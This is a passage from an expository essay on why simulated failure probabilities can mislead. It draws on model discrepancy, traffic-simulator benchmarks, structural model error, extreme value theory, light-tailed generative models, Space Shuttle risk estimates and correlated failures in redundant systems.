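Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that statisticians should include the simulator's error explicitly when they fit a simulator to data. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) gives their model as:

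y(x) = η(x; θ) + δ(x) + ε(x)

Here y is the observation under conditions x, η is the simulator's output with its unknown constants set to θ, and ε is measurement noise. Both θ and ε had other meanings above. The new term, δ, is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the right constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values.

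Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that leaving out δ can make estimates of physical constants biased and overconfident, according to *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022). Their example was a simple machine with a true efficiency of 0.65 that also lost some work to friction. Fitting a model without friction to the machine's output gave an efficiency of about 0.56. More measurements would have reduced the estimate's reported uncertainty without correcting it.

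Including δ corrected their predictions within the range of the data, but it creates an ambiguity that matters outside that range. Suppose the station's battery loses 1% of its capacity a year in a ten-year test. The ageing constant could be 1% a year with no model discrepancy, or 0.6% a year with a discrepancy that grows by 0.4 percentage points a year. Both fit the test perfectly. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) calls Kennedy and O'Hagan's model "unidentifiable", meaning that the data do not determine the values of its parts.

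By year 40, the first version predicts a loss of 40%. The second predicts 24% plus the discrepancy at that point, for which there are no data. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to the average that the engineers assumed at the start, usually zero, rather than simply continuing a trend. Its uncertainty also returns to the level they assumed.

How far is "far" depends on another assumption, the length of time over which errors stay similar. With a common formula and a length of five years, the correlation between the errors in years 10 and 40 is:

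e^(−30² / (2 × 5²)) = e^(−18) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

If the correlation length is 50 years, the correlation is 0.84. The ten-year test is then very informative about year 40, but it is worthless for that year under the other assumption, and it provides little evidence about which assumption is right.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan concluded that only realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy can resolve the ambiguity. For their machine, it helped to specify that friction always reduces the output and has no effect at zero effort. The station's engineers would need similar knowledge, such as a chemical reason why the battery's ageing cannot speed up. Some later methods avoid the ambiguity by defining the best constants as those that bring the simulator closest to the real system. But *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) cautions that identifying such constants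 does not guarantee that they match the true physical values or that the simulator will extrapolate reliably.

### How well simulated traffic matches real driving

Developers of traffic simulators have far more real data than the station's engineers do. Many of the newest simulators are neural networks trained on recordings of human drivers, and developers often test them with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), the simulator receives the start of a recorded traffic scene and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users.

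The challenge mainly tests distributions. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the distance between simulated and recorded paths as only a complementary measure. For the main score, a program makes histograms from the 32 versions and calculates how probable they make what the real road users did. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the statistics:

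- **Motion:** speed and acceleration, both in a straight line and in turning.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions.
- **Road:** distance to the road's edge, and leaving the road.

The results form a weighted "realism" score between 0 and 1. Collisions have extra weight because they are critical to safety (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

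A score of 0.8 does not mean that the traffic is 80% realistic. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, even a perfect simulator gives a probability of only one half to what the recorded driver did. The scores are more useful for comparing simulators:

| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| SUMO, which uses explicit driving rules | 0.653 |
| Self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by practising together | 0.68 |
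| Self-play with a little human data | 0.725 |
| SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |
| AutoWorld, which also learns from recorded driving | 0.7865 |

SUMO's score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), which used the challenge's 2024 edition, so the comparison with the others is rough. The middle three come from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). SMART had the highest realism score in that study, so a developer choosing by realism alone would pick it, even though its drivers collide more often than self-play's.

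For this reason, it helps to report crash rates separately, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does for collisions, driving off the road and traffic violations. The paper counts only moving road users, because errors in the recorded positions of parked cars can make them appear to overlap.

*AutoWorld* (2026) also gives results on nuPlan, a second collection of recorded driving. AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method, and its vehicles spent less time off the road. But 8% is still far too high for a model of real traffic. The human benchmark for Waymo's taxis was fewer than four injury crashes per million miles. Learned simulators are becoming good at ordinary driving over a few seconds, but these results do not justify reading a real crash rate directly from one.

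### From seconds to decades

Fifty years contain about 200 million stretches of eight seconds. A simulator that is accurate over short periods may or may not remain accurate over long ones, depending on what happens to its errors. Some errors disappear. For example, if the simulator makes the battery box two degrees too warm in the evening, the box can still cool to the outside temperature by morning.

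Others add up. Suppose the simulator understates the battery's loss of capacity by 0.0001 percentage points an hour. After a week, the total error is less than 0.02 points, which is probably too small to measure. After 50 years, it is:

438,300 × 0.0001 ≈ 44 percentage points

If errors of the same size were equally likely to be positive or negative each hour, most would cancel, and the typical total would be √438,300 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.07 points. A check lasting a few weeks could easily miss the difference between these two simulators.

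A long check can also mislead if conditions change slowly. Salako and Muhammad's main calculation assumes that a monitor's decisions are independent of each other. When they allow for doubt about this assumption, more successes raise the assessor's worst-case confidence at first but eventually lower it towards zero. A very long run of successes may only mean that the monitor has been in a stretch of easy conditions. Ten mild years at the station's site could make a poor simulator look good in the same way.

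### Whether small structural errors ruin long-range forecasts

In chaotic systems, an error grows faster as it gets larger. The best-known example is the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in today's weather can lead to completely different weather in a few weeks. Forecasters deal with this by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that this remedy can fail if the model's equations are even slightly wrong, a mistake they call structural model error. Choosing better values can correct a wrong constant, but not this kind of error.

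Their example is a pond of fish. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that it changes from week to week according to:

rₜ₊₁ = 4rₜ(1 − rₜ)

The true equation gives this formula a weight of 90% and adds a slightly different one with a weight of 10%:

rₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × 4rₜ(1 − rₜ) + 0.1 × (16/5) × rₜ(1 − 2rₜ² + rₜ³)

Frigg and colleagues compared a forecaster's equation with the true one. From the same starting point, the two equations' predictions for the next week never differ by more than 0.005. They ran 1,024 nearby starting points through both equations, and the two resulting distributions overlapped fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. They then repeated the experiment with 2,048 other sets of starting points. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter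 of cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to bet on. In the story, the forecaster opens a casino that offers odds based on them. Nine gamblers, who know no more than the casino, each bet a tenth of their money on events within a fixed range of probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times what they started with. In further trials, every casino went bankrupt within about 40 rounds.

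The casino survived when it set its odds as if no event had a probability below 20%. With a minimum of 5%, two gamblers still made money. For the station, even a 5% minimum would rule out any claim that the chance of loss is only 1%.

The station's owners have some reason to worry less, because they need to know only how often stations fail over many random histories, not the battery's charge in a particular week. In the pond, the two distributions became more alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both approached their long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that a changing system such as the climate may have no fixed pattern. The same applies to an ageing station in a changing climate.

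A system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Frigg and colleagues argue more broadly that many complex systems probably lack this property, so modellers should have to show that theirs has it. They call the damage from small structural errors the "hawkmoth effect", though *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people sometimes use the term loosely. Frigg and colleagues also admit that they know of no rigorous proof that the distributions must diverge in general.

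Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, dispute the broader claim. Structural stability is a very strict guarantee. One badly behaved neighbouring equation is enough to break it, even if all the others give nearly identical forecasts. Models of the solar system, for example, lack structural stability and still predict the planets' motions very well.

Nabergall and colleagues also think the pond is a poor guide to ordinary modelling mistakes. They prove that a modeller can add almost any term to an equation of this type and keep the one-week error as small as they like by scaling the term down. Some of the resulting equations soon depart from the original, while others stay close to it forever. The pond shows that a bad case exists, but not that such cases are common. They report that modellers usually find that small changes in structure do not make a big difference.

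They accept that structural errors sometimes dominate. About a week before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, one weather model accurately predicted its landfall while another predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and maintain that structural error limits, in principle, what a structurally unstable model can forecast.

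Nabergall and colleagues make the stronger case about how common the problem is, since nobody has shown that most small errors behave like the one in the pond. But a single counterexample shows that the station's engineers cannot assume nearly correct equations will give an accurate loss probability. They could replace their battery model with another that fits the ten-year test equally well and rerun the 50-year histories. If the chance of loss moves from 1% to 1.1%, the choice of model hardly matters, but if it moves to 4%, they need to learn more about how old batteries fail.

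## Why simulated probabilities of rare events can be wrong

Even a simulator with exactly the right equations needs probabilities for the weather, temperatures and faults it takes as inputs. There is usually enough data to estimate the probabilities of common values well, but the probabilities of rare values often depend on an assumption about how the pattern continues beyond the data.

The overheating battery from the importance sampling example shows how much can depend on that assumption. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated probability of exceeding the limit of 5 was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a reported error of 10%. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the share of readings above 1 rises only from 16% to 18%, but the probability of exceeding 5 rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten times the estimate. The reported error would still be 10%, because it covers only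 the simulation's sampling error. A mistake of this size is easy to make. The standard error of a standard deviation estimated from n independent readings is about σ/√(2n), which is 0.1 for 50 readings. Temperatures in neighbouring hours are far from independent, so 50 hourly readings would leave more uncertainty.

More readings would give an accurate standard deviation but might not reveal the shape of the tail. Suppose a vent sticks during one hour in 1,000, and the temperature then varies three times as widely as usual. The probability of a temperature more than five usual standard deviations above the mean becomes 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times the original estimate. A sample of 1,000 readings would contain one such hour on average, and about two times in three its temperature would be within three usual standard deviations of the mean, so nobody would notice it.

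### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory gives engineers a principled way to extend a distribution beyond the data. They choose a high threshold u and study only the amounts by which observations exceed it. Theorems from the 1970s show that, for a wide range of distributions, these excesses approach one family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

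P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same units as the data, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which extreme values are much more common. A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose the station's mast fails in a wind of 55 metres per second. Storms at the site exceed a threshold of 25 metres per second twice a year on average, and the amounts above that threshold have a scale parameter of 3 metres per second. The mast therefore fails at ten times that scale above the threshold.

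| Shape (ξ) | Chance that a storm above 25 m/s also exceeds 55 m/s | Chance of at least one such storm in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 34% |

The mast's risk is less than half of the 1% that the owners accept if the shape parameter is 0, but nine times that limit if the parameter is 0.1.

Fifty years of wind records would contain about 100 storms above the threshold. The usual large-sample standard error of the shape ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.11 for ξ = 0.1 and n = 100. All four rows of the table are therefore within two standard errors of an estimate of 0.1. The table somewhat exaggerates the problem because it holds the scale fixed, while a fit with a larger shape tends to have a smaller scale. Allowing for this narrows the gap between the rows for 0 and 0.2 from a factor of about 90 to about 30.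 Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 12,000 storms, or 6,000 years of records.

The method also assumes that the excesses are roughly independent, so several windy hours in one storm count once, and that all the storms come from the same distribution. The threshold must be high enough for the formula to be a good approximation, because a lower threshold lets in more ordinary values that do not follow the tail's pattern. But raising it leaves fewer observations to fit. *Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a related method. It also proves an error bound in which mistakes in the fitted tail count for more the further the tail is extended.

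Some systems depend much less on the far tail than others. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of independent random quantities exceeds a high limit. The sum usually exceeds the limit through many small contributions when each quantity has a light tail, but through one enormous contribution when the tails are heavy. Similarly, the station's battery might run down because many days in a row are slightly dark, whereas a single gust can break the mast.

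In one experiment, Huang and colleagues cut off the top 0.1% of each input distribution and recalculated the probability of an event whose true probability was about 10⁻⁵. For the heaviest-tailed inputs, nearly all of that probability disappeared. In another, they replaced the true distribution with a limited sample from it. For sums of ten quantities and a true probability of about 10⁻⁵, 1,000 data points gave reasonable estimates for light tails, but heavy tails needed about a million. Common methods for calculating the uncertainty greatly understated it. Fitting a generalised Pareto tail helped but introduced its own bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that for heavy-tailed problems it is safest to collect considerably more than 1/p data points, where p is the probability to be estimated, but engineers who could do that would have much less need to extrapolate.

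### When conditions change

An extrapolation from old records also assumes that the future will resemble them, and a small change in typical conditions can greatly change the probability of extremes. If the battery box warms by half a standard deviation over the decades, the share of hours more than one standard deviation above the original mean roughly doubles, from 16% to 31%. The probability of exceeding that mean by five standard deviations rises about twelvefold. Engineers can include a trend in the distribution, but they then have to extrapolate both the trend and the tail. A few decades of records may not show whether the distribution's scale or shape is changing too.

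New physical effects can also appear beyond the recorded range. For example, wind above a certain speed might lift gravel that breaks the solar panels. Even if the wind speeds followed the fitted curve perfectly, the curve would not account for this damage.

### Simulators that learn from data

Simulators built from neural networks face the same shortage of extreme data, and their training can worsen its effect. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) explains that training usually aims for a good fit to most of the data, so rare events have little influence on the trained model.

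Many such simulators generate examples by drawing random numbers from a normal distribution and passing them through a neural network. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that this always produces light tails, meaning that very large outputs are extremely rare. This is because very large inputs are extremely rare in a normal distribution, and the output of a finite network of the usual kind can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. More training data or a bigger network does not remove this limit. The proof does not show where the limit begins to matter, since a network with a large enough multiple could imitate a heavy tail over the range that engineers care about.

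Tam and Dunson's experiments suggest that the effect occurs in practice as well as in theory. They trained several networks on 10,000 points from a distribution with very heavy tails. The generated points matched the centre of the distribution well but included no outliers. Another network, trained on 4,096 days of returns from two American stock indices, reproduced the correlation between the indices but generated large gains and losses too rarely.

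Cherkaoui and colleagues measured where the shortfall starts in diffusion models, which generate examples by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on 25,000 examples from artificial distributions with 150 variables. The generated examples were reasonably accurate up to values that each variable exceeds about once in 10,000 examples. Beyond those values, the models increasingly underrepresented the extremes. For each variable, only two or three training examples are that extreme.

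Starting from heavier-tailed noise did not reliably solve the problem. One such model produced almost the same far tail before and after training, so its extremes came mainly from the noise its designers had chosen. Even if they had matched real extremes, that would have been little evidence that the model had learned anything about them. Cherkaoui and colleagues' remedy fits a Pareto tail to a few thousand real examples and stretches the generated extremes to match, which depends on the same kind of extrapolation as the forecast for the station's mast. It greatly improved the tails for artificial data and rainfall, but produced too many of the very largest wildfires.

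The extreme events missing from traffic simulations are often human mistakes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that models fitted to real driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because they represent rare behaviour poorly. Ordinary car-following and lane-changing models assume that drivers avoid crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a small probability of ignoring other vehicles or traffic signals for a while. They adjusted these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of crashes matched five years of records from Michigan. This is sensible when such records exist, but the simulation then matches them partly because it was fitted to them.

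Learning from data does not always make predictions of extremes worse. An earlier assessment of three AI weather models concluded that they were structurally limited in forecasting record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that this limit applies to AI models in general, citing newer systems that produce a range of forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that 39–45% of observed heat records were hotter than every forecast in a physics-based set. The figures for two AI systems were 9–17% and 11–21%, and physics-based forecasts with a statistical correction did about as well as the AI systems. These results are good evidence about forecasting a particular heatwave from the current state of the atmosphere. But the station's simulator has to estimate how often heatwaves occur over 50 years, which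 is a different task.

### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

Extreme value theory deals with larger values of quantities that people have already measured. It cannot give the probability of a kind of fault that nobody has recorded.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the total probability of all unseen kinds. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then:

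probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

Suppose older stations recorded 600 faults, including 12 kinds that occurred once each. If someone removed one entry at random, the chance that no other entry was of the same kind would be 12/600, or 2%. The estimate assumes that the next fault has the same 2% chance of being a new kind. If the new station has ten faults in its 50 years, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is about 18%. If one new kind in ten were fatal, new kinds of fault alone would give a loss probability of about 2%, twice the owners' limit.

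The estimate doesn't identify the new faults or show how many are fatal. It also depends on how engineers classify the faults in the log. If they label every fault "pump failure" or "power failure", few kinds will appear only once. And it assumes that the new station has the same mix of faults as the old stations, although a new design usually brings new faults.

It would be a mistake to use the formula to estimate the probability of a new kind of fault from a simulated log. If the simulator contains 200 kinds of fault, enough runs will produce each of them many times, and the estimate will fall to zero no matter how many real kinds the simulator omits.

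Faults that are negligible individually can add up to a serious risk. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated cars, calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that rare surprises could prevent developers from ever reaching the required safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to an inverse lottery. They are very rare per mile, and most of the individual events that cause them are probably missing from the training data.

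Suppose 10,000 different surprises could each destroy the station, and each occurs once in 10 million years. Together they would destroy it once in 1,000 years on average, five times the permitted rate. A trial of 14,900 real station-years would produce about 15 losses, almost certainly from 15 different causes. Fixing all 15 causes would reduce the failure rate by only 0.15%. If a single fault had caused all the losses, one repair would have removed the whole risk.

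Koopman's argument shows what would happen if the tail were this heavy, but it doesn't establish that it is. For automated cars, road experience can limit how much harm surprises might cause. Waymo's rate of injury crashes includes those caused by surprises, so surprises cannot have caused injury crashes at a higher rate than that on the streets where it drives. The station's owners have no such limit. They could instead design for broad classes of trouble, for example by making the station shut down safely whenever its power use is abnormal, whatever the cause. This would help against many surprises that no one had listed, provided they had an effect the station could detect.

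### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose the engineers have done their best with all these problems and the simulator gives a failure probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability of failure if the reasoning behind the number is sound. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the reasoning is sound. Then:

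P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and a 1% chance of failure if it is, the total is:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total probability is 10,000 times the simulated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the simulated probability a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist's spoken estimate that the Large Hadron Collider had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of creating a disastrous black hole, when the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater.

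Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

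If a simulation that calculates a probability of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, because the calculated probability is already close to zero. When the calculated probability is 30%, a flaw could mean that the true risk is substantially lower or higher.

A more serious objection is that the 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are guesses, though there is some evidence for the first. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Engineers may check a safety simulation more carefully than most papers, but it would be hard to defend a claim that the chance of a serious flaw in a sizeable program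 is well below 1 in 1,000.

There is much less evidence about the chance of failure if the model is flawed, since many flaws are harmless, as in Ord and colleagues' main example. Physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. Physicists noticed a flaw in it only after the collider had run for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had not survived. Correcting this flaw lowered the estimated risk to less than 10⁻¹² per year.

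The objection therefore shows that 10⁻⁵ is not a precise estimate. If the chance of a flaw is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the chance of failure given a flaw is from 0.1% to 10%, the result ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. But even the lowest result is 100 times the simulated figure, so the objection does not justify trusting that figure. To accept the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and still get a total below two in a billion, one has to claim that the chance of failure given a flaw is at most one in a million, which is also a guess and a much bolder one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk decisions in general often depend on contested expert judgements, because nothing better exists and doing nothing is also a choice.

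Ord and colleagues still see a use for calculation. A second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first if the two are independent. The station's owners could ask another team to build a separate simulator, but if both simulators used the same weather table, an error in it would affect both.

For the station, the correction is less dramatic because the target is 1% rather than one in a billion. Suppose the simulated chance of loss is 0.2%, the simulator has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a station whose simulator is flawed has a 5% chance of loss:

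0.002 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.16%

The simulated station easily meets the requirement, but the real one probably does not.

### Predicted and actual risk of the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle has an unusually full record of both predicted risks and actual losses. After *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman investigated how NASA had judged the Shuttle's reliability. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

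The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, were lost. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of the risk, and about 39% at the engineers' estimate. But two losses are a small sample, and on their own they are compatible with an average risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight.

The average also doesn't show how much the risk changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model that incorporated 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The table compares Hamlin's results with other estimates. The contractor's figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, and most of the rest come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin,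 Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Contractor's study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| Contractor's later update | 1 in 248 |
| Risk assessment of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Hindsight: first flight, 1981 | 1 in 12 |
| Hindsight: by 2011 | 1 in 90 |
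| Actual losses, all flights | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports slightly different figures from the same reassessment, with a 1 in 9 chance of loss on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one loss or none was about 25%.

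So even the engineers probably underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of about ten. The hindsight figures also come from a model, and a model revised after two accidents may give too much weight to the causes of those accidents. But one forecast in Benjamin and colleagues' comparison was less optimistic, putting the risk at 1 in 35.

Feynman found no sound calculation behind the managers' figure, so it does not show that a careful simulation can be wrong by a factor of thousands. A better example for the station is a model of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded some of these seals on earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. Engineers calculated the erosion from a formula fitted to data on a similar material, although some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Feynman wrote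 of this model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Officials noted that the worst erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that they did not understand why the erosion varied and so could not rule out erosion three times worse.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents revealed those causes. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris began to hit the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk rose by about 80%. Foam from the tank later destroyed *Columbia*. A probability calculated for the old foam would have been out of date as soon as the process changed.

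Benjamin and colleagues also reran the hindsight model without the lessons of the two accidents, to estimate how much of the risk people had missed. Just before *Challenger*, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted from the knowledge of the time. They found a similar gap for nuclear reactors. A major American study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but three occurred worldwide in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The study had left out important causes of two of those melts, such as the poor instruments in the control room at Three Mile Island.

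These comparisons are a better basis for the owners' safety factor than a guess. For a new system, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding an allowance for unknown and underestimated risks. If the makers use familiar technology and are under little pressure, the allowance would be about equal to the calculated risk, so the station's simulated chance of loss would have to be below 0.5% to keep the total below 1%. For a programme like the Shuttle, the allowance would be about four times the calculated risk, and the simulated chance would have to be below 0.2%. Under extreme pressure, the allowance would be up to nine times the calculated risk, and the simulated chance would have to be below 0.1%.

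The allowances come mainly from rockets and spacecraft with a high risk of loss on each flight, so the owners should not use them to turn a simulated probability of one in a billion into one in 100 million. Benjamin and colleagues would drop the allowance only after the same or an equivalent system had completed at least 125 flights or other cycles of operation and its risk appeared to have levelled off. In the rockets they studied, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and corrected the causes. A single station that nobody visits has no later flights on which to make those corrections.

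## Interactions that the model leaves out

Parts with separate jobs can still affect each other, as when a piece of foam came loose from the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and broke the front edge of the orbiter's wing. A dependence like this is called an unmodelled coupling if the simulator has no way to represent it.

Suppose the station has three pumps, any one of which can do the whole job, and severe cold can stop all three at once. If the simulator samples each pump's failures independently and ignores the weather, the effect of the cold is an unmodelled coupling. If it includes a probability that cold stops all three pumps together, the model contains a common-cause failure. If it sets that probability at 1% when it should be 5%, the model has a wrong parameter.

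Engineers can correct a wrong parameter by changing an input, and can try other values to see how much it matters, but no choice of inputs corrects for a coupling that the model leaves out. Suppose a model treats three coupled pumps as independent. Raising the failure rate of every pump might give the right chance of losing all three, but the simulator would then predict far too many single failures. The results would also wrongly show a benefit from adding a fourth pump.

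Couplings can take several paths:

| Path | Example at the station |
|---|---|
| Physical side effect | Heat from the radio dries out the seal of the pump next to it |
| Shared cause | All the pumps have seals from the same faulty batch of rubber |
| Shared resource | The heater and the pumps start together and drain the battery |
| Human response | Staff in a distant office restart the controller after every alarm, and each restart uses up charge |
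| Feedback through the surroundings | Waste heat thaws the frozen ground under the mast, which begins to lean |

Shared resources are probably the easiest to simulate, because the program already tracks power and computing time. Physical side effects are harder, because one specialist may model the radio's heat and another the pump's wear, and the two models affect each other only if somebody connects them. Human responses are harder still, since people change what they do when the system surprises them.

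### Why redundancy depends on independence

Omitted couplings do the most damage where a design relies on spares. If each of the three pumps has a 10⁻³ chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops every pump:

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

The chance of losing all three is now 50,000 times higher, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before.

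| Pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With shared failures, the third and fourth pumps add almost no reliability. To get near 10⁻⁹ with three pumps, the engineers would have to keep the shared fraction below about one in a million, and no realistic amount of pump testing could confirm a fraction that small.

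Engineers can make physical failures more independent by keeping the units apart. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, accept the assumption of independence for hardware with separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. Separation does not help with design faults, which Littlewood and Strigini note are ignored in the usual redundancy calculations. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triple system.

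Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design faults. One proposed remedy, N-version programming, has separate teams write the same program and lets the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together at some point in an hour is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testing cannot determine the actual figure, because any two versions must fail together no more often than the whole system is allowed to fail, which makes their joint failures just as hard to observe as system failures.

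### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. They gave students at two American universities, about 3,000 miles apart, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They did not allow the students to discuss the work. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared every answer with that of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested several million times.

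The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed on any of the million inputs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
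|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

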